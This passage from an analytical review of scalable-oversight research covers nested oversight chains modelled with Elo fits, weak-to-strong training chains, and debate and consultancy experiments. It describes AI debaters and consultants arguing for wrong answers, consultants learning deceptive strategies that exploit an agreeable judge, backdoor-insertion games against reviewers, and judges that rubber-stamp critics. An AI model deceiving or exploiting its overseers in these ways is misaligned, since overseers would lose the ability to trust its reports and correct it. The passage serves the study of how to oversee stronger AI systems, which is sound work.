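The first judge loses most of its importance only when chaining greatly raises the success rate. In the 500-point example, where chaining hardly helps, the same 100-point improvement in the first judge raises one-step success from 15.1% to 24.0% and the best chain's success from 18.4% to 25.0%.

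The answer also changes if the overseen system's line is flat, as it roughly was for the debaters on all four datasets. The strongest debaters are then no harder to judge than the weakest, so intermediate overseers add nothing. Engels and colleagues' case analysis likewise finds that a single step is best when the line is flat up to the target. Success then depends entirely on the first judge, and improving that judge has its full effect. Nested oversight therefore makes the first judge less important under relative dependence and is unnecessary under absolute dependence.

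### The estimates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues applied the same method to their fitted lines, choosing the best number of steps for each game. For a target 400 points of general Elo above the first overseer, they estimate success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Because the slopes differ, these figures would change if the first overseer had a different general Elo, even if the gap stayed at 400 points.

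The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions published an online summary of the work by Engels and colleagues, which concludes from these numbers that "Debate looks workable". This is a misreading, because a judge that guesses in Debate is right 50% of the time, and 51.7% is hardly better. Engels and colleagues point out that the Debate curve levels off at about 50% for this reason. The Elo formula has no built-in floor, but a judge that guesses will win half its games and so get about the same rating as the debaters. If the debaters' line is flat, the predicted success rate then stays near 50% however large the gap becomes.

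Engels and colleagues add that random players almost never win the other games, but this isn't true of Mafia. Villagers voting at random would win at least 37.5% of single games, far more than the 13.5% estimated for the best chain, so the estimate may be too pessimistic.

In Backdoor Code, the best number of steps first rises and then falls. At low levels of general ability, reviewers are better at their role than equally capable attackers are at theirs, so two steps beat one over a range of gaps. But the attackers' line is steeper, so at higher levels they overtake reviewers of equal ability. One step is then best again, for the same reason as when A is zero. In their online summary, Engels and colleagues say that success in their games falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. This can't be true of Debate if its curve levels off at 50%.

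All of these numbers fall far short of the standards that Engels and colleagues cite for other dangerous technologies, such as fewer than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation for a US nuclear reactor. In the worked example with an 800-point gap and slopes of 1, reaching even 99% would require a same-level lead of about 1,240 points, which means the overseer would have to beat an equally capable system in more than 99.9% of games. Developers would also have to repeat the process for later systems. If each run had a 99% chance of success and any failure were permanent, their chance of still being in control would fall to one half after 69 runs.

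### From separate games to a real chain

Engels and colleagues calculated the estimates by multiplying the results of separate games. They did not run an experiment in which the winner of one game, or the system it had overseen, played in the next. They acknowledge that the links in a real chain may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or partly cancel.

Dependence between links may by itself do less damage than one would expect. If four links each succeed 90.9% of the time, the chain succeeds 68.3% of the time when the links are independent and up to 90.9% when they tend to fail on the same occasions. If their failures never overlap, the chain succeeds 63.6% of the time, which is the lowest rate any pattern of correlation can produce as long as each link really has a 90.9% success rate. Correlation can do more harm when the links are weaker. Two links that each succeed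 42.9% of the time could form a chain that never succeeds. The more serious question is whether a success rate measured in a separate game still holds when the overseer is itself a product of the chain.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does much of the research needed to decide whether the next is safe. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Agents with the same training data and weights will also share errors, so ten papers that appear to offer independent evidence of safety may all rest on one false assumption.

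This kind of failure goes unnoticed, which makes it worse than the product formula suggests. The formula treats every failed link alike, but developers who know that a link has failed can stop or try again. If they wrongly believe it has succeeded, they will promote an unreliable system to overseer, and every later link will start from a lower success rate than the fitted line predicts. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that, besides showing that the next agent has no hidden aims, its developers need to know whether they can check its research well enough to rely on it when assessing the generation after that.

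The games have no step that turns an overseen system into a trustworthy overseer. Voting out a Mafia player doesn't make that player a loyal villager, and a debater who argued for the wrong answer is no more honest after losing. A real chain would need training between links, which could fail even when the overseer's verdicts were right and could also undo earlier progress. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that safety can get steadily worse over successive rounds in which a model learns from its own outputs, even when the first model looks safe and its outputs are harmless. The experiments covered two model families of up to 32 billion parameters. They had no stronger overseen system, so they don't test nested oversight directly, but they show that a check at the start of a chain may be weak evidence about the models produced later.

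The assumption of straight lines is another weak point. The models in the experiments span only 274 points of general Elo, so a chain covering 400 points must include at least one system outside the tested range. Engels and colleagues assume that neither side reaches a plateau. They consider what happens if the first overseer or the final target has reached one, and conclude that the sloped part of the curves is enough for the analysis. But they don't consider that overseers might stop improving partway up the chain.

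In the 800-point example, suppose overseers gain no further skill after the first 400 points. The last overseer worth using is then 400 points below the target, and its link succeeds only 76% of the time. The best chain's success rate falls from 68% to about 63%. The drop would be larger over a larger total gap, because this last overseer would be further below the target.

### Training chains that researchers have built

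*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The closest experimental evidence comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. Several groups have turned this into a chain by using each trained student as the next teacher. None of the teachers or students in these chains was trying to deceive anyone, and a mistake at one link didn't make the chain fail, since students often outperformed their teachers. The experiments therefore can't confirm the product formula, but they can show whether several small steps work better than one large one and whether a model trained by a weaker supervisor makes a good supervisor itself.

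The first results were mixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues inserted two intermediate model sizes between the weakest teacher and the strongest student. This clearly helped on chess puzzles, especially with the largest students, but it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences between chatbot answers. They explained that on chess, a single step recovered less of the performance gap as the distance between teacher and student grew, so shorter steps had an advantage. On the other tasks, recovery did not fall with distance in this way. This matches the Elo model, which implies that when the line is flat, splitting a gap doesn't help because a larger gap is no harder to cross.

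Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got a larger benefit on chess puzzles by filtering the teacher's answers. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations which answers were correct, then kept only the highest-rated answers. Their chain ran from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which solved 6.9% of the puzzles, up to one with 14 billion.

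| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | One step from the smallest teacher | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| All answers eligible | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Filtered answers | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The chain added 4.1 percentage points with the filter and only 1.0 without it. With the filter, its advantage over a single step grew from 1.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 2.1 at 8 billion. This suggests that chains work much better when something removes errors between links. However, the filter was trained on puzzles with known solutions, and overseers of systems beyond human ability may have such solutions only for easier problems, or not at all. In other experiments in *Trust Functions*, filters trained on one set of questions still worked on a different set of the same kind, but they worked less well when the type of task changed.

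*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result on mathematics problems. In this method, the student writes its own solutions, and the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how likely the teacher was to write it. Only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned from correct answers through reinforcement learning. Each larger teacher in the chains had been the student in the previous step.

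In all eight chains, the final student scored lower than the same student trained directly by the smallest teacher. With the study's standard training method, a student with 14 billion parameters reached 76.8% through the full chain and 77.7% when trained directly. Longer chains also did slightly worse than shorter ones. The differences range from 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points, so the smaller ones could be noise, but all are in the same direction.

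More important for nested oversight, the intermediate teachers scored higher than the original teacher but taught less well. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced by the first link solved 53.0% of the problems, compared with 39.8% for the original teacher, but its student ended up slightly worse than the original teacher's student. In a comparison outside the chains, a partly trained 3-billion-parameter teacher scored 66.0% and its student reached 73.8%, while a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 63.6% and its student reached 77.5%. Bao and colleagues suggest that each link may pass on only some of what the original teacher learned.

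Engels and colleagues assume in their model that an overseer's skill follows from its general ability, so any system with enough general ability can serve in the chain. These results are evidence against that assumption, although they are about teaching rather than catching deception. How a model acquired its ability can affect how well it supervises the next one, and a benchmark score may not reveal the difference.

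## Debates where only the debaters have read the source text

In the Elo experiments, stronger debaters made little difference to a judge who could not see the story, but in several earlier experiments with the same kind of stories, they made the judge more accurate. Those earlier experiments date from 2022 to 2024, when most researchers created the gap by hiding a text rather than choosing a weaker judge. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, each with two possible answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. Kenton and colleagues then added tasks such as mathematics and coding, with nothing hidden from the judge, and found the benefits of debate much less consistent on those tasks.

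### When arguments did not help

The first attempts failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers, some right and some wrong. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to answer each question. They could always search the story, and were sometimes also given the quotations, or both the quotations and the arguments. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong answer met both of the study's tests for being tempting, quotations raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

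One possible reason was that the writers had not responded to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also selected 16 better judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who had only the story and the quotations. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the arguments and rebuttals helped.

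In both studies, the judges could look at the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, suspected that those judges had learned more from skimming it than from the arguments, so they hid the story from their own judges completely. They also let judges question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, so a debater who lied could never count on speaking last.

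The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, while a consultant had twice as much space. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log2(p) − 0.05t

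where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Honest probabilities earn the best average score under this rule, and the penalty discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so judges had very little to go on before the arguments began.

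GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in some sessions, but the judges were always people.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | New quotation per round (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 362 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 169 |

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy by a statistically significant 10 percentage points when humans argued, but there was no clear difference when GPT-4 argued. Michael and colleagues considered the human debaters much more skilled than GPT-4, so they took this as evidence that better debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

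The evidence for that trend is weak. Replacing GPT-4 with people changed accuracy by 6 points in each format, but the standard error of each change is about 5 or 6 points. GPT-4 was also weak in unusual ways. It often reused quotations, and it was so bad at lying that judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). A better test would compare many debaters of the same kind that differ mainly in how persuasive they are.

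### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran this test with 20 debaters built from four language models. They made the models more persuasive without training them, mostly by best-of-N sampling. The debater writes N versions of its argument and submits the one that another model, which hasn't seen the story, rates most likely to persuade the judge. The researchers also tried having a model that had read the story suggest improvements, but this worked less well.

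To rate persuasiveness, the researchers held a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Each debater played four matches against others, arguing both sides of every question, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to the win rates. These ratings require no answer key because they depend only on which debater's answer the judge chose. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions and measured the judge's accuracy.

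Judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' rating. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate tournament ratings for arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Extra persuasive skill therefore helped the honest side more than the dishonest side, at least on these questions, which may explain the rise in accuracy.

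The table shows results for the researchers' most optimized debater, GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 arguments. They selected the 21 human judges from 30 recruits, partly for how often the judges agreed with one another.

| Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more (estimated) |

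Human judges also did worse with weaker debaters, although these debates used different questions. The two weaker debaters were 139 Elo points apart, but people judged their debates about equally well. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them, so a rating from a model judge is only a rough guide to how a debater will affect people.

Selecting among existing arguments is a mild form of optimization, and training could push debaters much further. The first attempt at training them did not produce the same result. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, rewarding each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The debaters' Elo ratings rose, but the judge's accuracy showed no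 strong trend with those ratings. Training the judge had a clearer effect. Its accuracy, averaged over the debaters, rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps, while a judge trained without the arguments stayed at about 67%.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a link between debater training and judge accuracy. Their debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, far smaller than the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The debater first learned to imitate debates from the studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al., then debated copies of itself. On each turn it wrote two speeches, and the debate was continued to a verdict from each. Training then raised the probability of the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer, by an amount that depended on the difference in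 confidence.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, a lead of about 270 Elo points. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions that the debater had not trained on. This is encouraging because the training did not reward accuracy directly, but the increase is modest given how much more persuasive the debater became.

### Persuasion without an opponent

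Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend in consultancy. As consultants became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. The researchers think this happened because earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, and optimization then gave them a chance to discover deceptive approaches.

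Part of this trend is a matter of arithmetic. Let a be the share of right answers that the judge accepts from a consultant and b the share of wrong answers. If the consultant argues for each equally often, then

consultant's win rate = (a + b)/2
judge's accuracy = (1 + a − b)/2

A judge that always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer in half the cases. If the consultant wins 90% of the time, accuracy can't exceed 60%, and it reaches 60% only if the judge accepts every right answer and 80% of the wrong ones. Debates between two copies of a model have no such limit, because one copy has to lose each time. A judge's tendency to agree can therefore lower accuracy in consultancy while having little effect on accuracy in debate.

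The main objection to the contrast that Khan and colleagues reported is that their AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. For this reason, Julian Michael called the judge "way too exploitable by consultancy" in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with their consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant had trained to persuade it. In response, they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from the earlier studies. This made it more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence better matched how often it was right.

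Against this judge, training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. The agreeable judge therefore probably caused much of the earlier decline in accuracy with more persuasive consultants. Accuracy still improved with more persuasive debaters, so that benefit did not depend on the agreeable judge.

I would be wrong to treat consultancy as harmless on this evidence, though: a consultant that wins half its sessions hasn't become very persuasive.

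A judge with no leaning either way would also give 50%. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, skilled human consultants did much more damage, deceiving human judges in 40% of the sessions where they argued for the wrong answer.

The consultant that Arnesen and colleagues trained also learned worse habits than the debater. It quoted less from the story as training went on, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Much of what it learned worked mainly on the judge it had trained against. When the researchers added an untrained GPT-4o as a second judge, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants.

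### Better evidence or better reasoning

In two of these studies, making the debaters more persuasive while keeping the same judge made the judge more accurate, even though it widened the gap between debaters and judge. Khan and colleagues ran their tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, then repeated it with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, was the most accurate at every level of debater.

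Stronger debaters and stronger judges both helped, which fits neither of the simple rules for how success depends on judge and debater. If success depended only on the judge's ability (absolute dependence), stronger debaters would have made no difference. If it depended on the gap between judge and debaters (relative dependence), and stronger debaters helped by widening that gap, a stronger judge would have hurt by narrowing it. Longer debates also hurt the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which became markedly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held up.

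The hidden story offers a simple explanation for why stronger debaters helped. Suppose that each story contains one passage that settles the question, and that the honest debater finds it with probability q. If the judge is always right after seeing the passage and otherwise guesses, accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/2

Increasing q from 50% to 80% raises accuracy from 75% to 90%, even though the judge reasons no better. The dishonest debater gains less from the same skill, because no passage in the story settles the question in favour of the wrong answer.

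Several results support this explanation. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. More persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, and when human judges erred in debates, the most common cause was that the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly. Arnesen and colleagues found that training nearly doubled the number of words debaters quoted.

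Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much the debaters' replies to each other contributed, by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate was 9 points more accurate than a single consultant, and 7 of those points came from hearing both sides and comparing them. Rebuttal accounts for at most the other 2, and some of that may be due to training, since the consultants had learned to persuade without an opponent. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates.

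Judges' accuracy doesn't depend only on how much of the text is quoted, however. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%, but judges were less accurate after consultancy. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the passage that matters. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to supply that evidence, which is an advantage even if neither side's reasoning plays much part.

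Quotations help judges less when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage was access to the story, and that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. They had turned to stories hidden from the judge after debate failed to help in most of their tests with nothing hidden. Valentine, one of the paper's authors, later cautioned that they had tried the earlier setup for only a few weeks.

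If stronger debaters help mainly by finding better quotations, further improvement should stop helping once most debaters can find them. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the trend reported by Khan and colleagues is already ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters. That would fit the debaters' flat line on QuALITY in the Elo experiments.

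## Debates where the judge sees the same material as the debaters

When the judge sees the same material as the debaters, the debaters can help only by supplying reasoning or knowledge that the judge lacks, and only if the judge can follow it. In experiments with this setup, the benefits of debate depend heavily on which model is judging.

### Four judges on nine tasks

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues was the first broad test. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could see a text. In five others (general knowledge, common misconceptions, short logical deductions, school maths and graduate-level science), the judge and debaters saw only the question and two possible answers. In the ninth, they all saw questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in all the main debates and was also one of the four models that served as judges.

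The table shows how debate changed each judge's accuracy, compared with the same judge unaided.

| Judge | Text hidden | Nothing hidden (five text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no improvement | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Stronger judges were generally more accurate, but they didn't gain more from debate. When judges saw the same material as the debaters, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, both did worse after a debate than on their own. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that there was no capability gap between Gemini Pro 1.5 and the debaters. They therefore treat the two judges in the middle as the best guide to scalable oversight, and conclude that debate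 had little or no benefit.

This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers reached it after seeing the results, and it leaves evidence from only two judges. The gain for GPT-3.5 has a p-value of 0.037, so a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. The gain would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

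A debate could plausibly make a judge as strong as the debaters less accurate, because the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't and half of what it reads argues for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates. If so, training a model to judge debates might reduce the loss of accuracy.

On the logic task, the researchers read 12 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty logic. More capable debaters would probably not have prevented most of these errors. The researchers also read 12 wrongly judged debates about common misconceptions, where the causes were more varied. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer.

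Judge strength also mattered when a debater could choose which answer to defend. An opponent then had to argue for the other answer, even if the first debater had chosen correctly. When judges saw the same material as the debaters, the strongest judge was about as accurate in this format as in open consultancy, but weaker judges were less accurate than in consultancy. They caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, which lowered their overall accuracy because most of the answers were right.

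### Stronger debaters against the same judge

Kenton and colleagues then varied the debaters. They used the same four models, plus a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the best of four arguments, and fitted Elo ratings to the results of one-round debates. When a text was hidden from the judge, debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate. When nothing was hidden, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, but on these tasks the advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating.

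The overall conclusion that stronger debaters make judges more accurate therefore rests mostly on the hidden-text tasks. This comparison also used debates without rebuttals, so it didn't test whether stronger debaters are better at exposing each other's errors.

A later replication used 100 grade-school maths problems, each with an invented wrong answer and a false proof to support it. Four models judged one-round debates among seven debaters. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the unaided judge. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

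In that experiment, however, the debaters' persuasiveness ratings clearly didn't track their general ability. GPT-4o came last with two of the judges and no higher than fifth with the others, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo came first with two. The flat trend is evidence that persuasiveness alone doesn't help on maths problems, but it is little evidence of what happens as debaters become more capable.

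### Five pairings and their solve rates

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on harder problems: 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposer's solution, whereas opponents in the 2024 study had to attack even good ones. They compared this format with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

The table's solve rates are for each model working alone. The gap is the difference between those rates in percentage points, and the gain is the increase in the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy, in hundredths.

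| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gap | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |

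The gap in solve rates doesn't predict the gain. On code, two pairings have nearly identical gaps, but one gained 14 points and the other almost nothing. The pairing with the largest gap on code also gained nothing. The small changes for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pairing are not statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for Qwen.

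The judge's own solve rate explains the results across the two tasks no better. On code alone, only the strongest judge benefited from debate, which would fit a threshold between 59% and 65%. But the judges on the puzzles solved far fewer problems and still benefited. Those judges are much more capable models in general, and the puzzles are much harder than the programming problems, so a threshold in general ability could still explain the results. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their pairings can't rule this out.

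The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on instructions that told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the solution independently. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the judge's score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancy but hardly changed after debate. The gain from debate fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. Removing them also made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read, and debate still gave it no advantage.

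Debate also raised accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three pairings that benefited on macro-F1, and by only about 1 point in the other two. Macro-F1 alone could have exaggerated the gains, because it can favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more likely to accept solutions, so this could have lowered its score.

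Most of this improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini pairing, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of all verdicts after consultancy and 8.3% after debate. It rejected a correct solution in less than 1% of verdicts in both cases.

### The critic-judge gap

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic offers the judge a "usable advantage". For this, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

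The critic-judge gap is the macro-F1 of the critic's decisions to agree or disagree, minus the macro-F1 of the judge when it reads the problem and solution without any arguments. It differs from the gap in solve rates because a model may be good at checking solutions that it could not have produced. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at solving the problems, so that ability alone doesn't explain why only three benefited. The benefit depends on whether the critic checks solutions better than the judge does.

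The table below shows critic-judge gaps calculated from the published error counts. The gap for gpt-oss is −6 points, although the researchers call it slightly negative. The next column shows how much the judge's score rose when the judge read the critic's opening assessment along with the solution. The last two columns show how often correct verdicts included the judge's own checks, such as tracing the code or testing a rule against the examples.

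| Judge | Critic-judge gap | Gain from the critic's opening | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19 | 18.5 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 17.7 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12 | 14.0 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −6 | −1.6 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2.3 | 67% | 53% |

Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited and failed in the other two. The drop in checking was especially large for gpt-oss-20B, which usually examined the solution for itself when it had no critic but often did not when it had one.

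In one programming problem, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals that no tree could have. The Qwen3.5-35B judge worked out the smallest possible total for itself, then tested the program on a tree with three nodes, where the minimum is 5, and found that it accepted 3. The judge correctly rejected the solution, which it had accepted when there was no critic.

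In the other case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1. The critic identified zero as the failing input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and accepted the solution with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The evidence about checking is weaker than the evidence about the critic-judge gap. A Claude Opus model labelled the judges' behaviour from transcripts, and no human verified its labels. Each rate also comes from a sample, with a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 percentage points for the programming judges. The fall from 82% to 31% is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but the fall from 67% to 53% might be.

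It is also unclear whether the gains came from checking or from the judge copying the critic. A judge that only copied would score the same as the critic, so its gain would equal the critic-judge gap. In the three successful pairings, the actual gains are within about 2 points of that gap. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both columns subtract the score of the judge reading the solution alone, but the results still look much like what copying would produce.

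The researchers later found that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall on code was 0.88 when the critic was right and only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that judges probably often rubber-stamped the critic. Some of that drop is expected, since the questions critics get wrong are likely harder. But the high rates of checking don't rule out deference, because they cover only correct verdicts. A judge might also work through a mistaken criticism and still accept it.

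The value of a stronger judge depends on whether it checks the critic's claims. If the judge only adopts the critic's view, a large capability gap between critic and judge is enough for debate to help, and the judge's ability to check adds little. To do better than the critic, the judge must recognise when the critic is wrong. Testing the effects of the gap and of checking separately would require pairing a good critic with a judge that doesn't check, or a careful judge with a critic no better than itself. None of the five pairings clearly does either.

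Argument after the critic's opening didn't help the judges in any of the pairings. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the full debate and the critic's opening alone led to the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. The later speeches swayed the Qwen3-4B judge more often, changing 132 of its 988 verdicts, but didn't improve its score. Extra rounds did help a weakened judge in the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where the debaters had learned to use those rounds.

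### Making only the judge stronger

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The new judge read the same solutions and arguments, so only the judge's ability changed.

| What the judge reads | Score of the 35B judge | Score of the 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
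| Debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

Without a critic, the stronger judge scored 11 to 14 points higher than the weaker one. With a critic, it scored hardly any higher, so debate was in this case a substitute for a better judge. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points with the weaker judge to 3.3 with the stronger one, or from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler instructions.

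The critic scored about 0.86, which seems to have been the upper limit for both judges and would explain why a better judge didn't help. The 122B judge scored within about 5 points of the critic after reading the solution alone, and the critic's opening raised its score by 4.6. This judge also used the same model as the critic, so the two probably tended to miss the same errors. An equally capable judge from a different developer might have caught more of the critic's mistakes.

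In these results, the judge's final score doesn't fit either absolute or relative dependence. Under both rules, a better judge should score higher when the debaters are fixed, but here the score stayed the same. The gain over the judge reading the solution alone does resemble relative dependence, because it shrank as the judge approached the critic's level. The final score matters more to someone who needs a reliable verdict, and here it seems to have depended mostly on the critic.

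The rerun covers only one change of judge on one type of task. The researchers tried a similar change with the smaller Qwen pairing, but didn't report the replacement judge's scores because it so often got stuck repeating itself.

The proposed rule also rests on only five pairings, as Elasky and colleagues emphasise. A measure unrelated to debate's benefits would still have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. They considered more than one measure, so the clean separation is weak evidence. The critic-judge gap and the gain are also close in size, which is more persuasive, even after allowing for the part of the match that is automatic.

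They later added three pairings on competition maths. The larger Qwen judge again benefited from debate, scoring 0.690, compared with 0.535 after consultancy and 0.641 when it read only the solutions. The gpt-oss judge now also did better after debate (0.746) than after consultancy (0.682), but it scored 0.750 without any arguments, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy did. Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge, did worse after debate (0.575) than without arguments (0.625).

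### Judges that do worse than guessing

Jiang and colleagues created a much larger gap by using questions that require expert knowledge. They took multiple-choice questions from three difficult benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and kept 620 cases in which two strong models chose different answers and one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, which answered only 11% to 26% of the questions correctly by themselves.

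In the debates, each strong model defended its original answer for five rounds. The researchers compared this with a collaborative protocol called disagreement resolution, in which the two models looked for the exact point where they disagreed and could change their answers. The judge then read their final positions.

The judges' accuracy averaged 19.6% unaided, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Most questions had more than two options, but the debate presented only two, one of which was always correct, so a judge choosing between them at random would be right half the time. On average, the debates therefore helped the judges no more than being told which two answers to consider.

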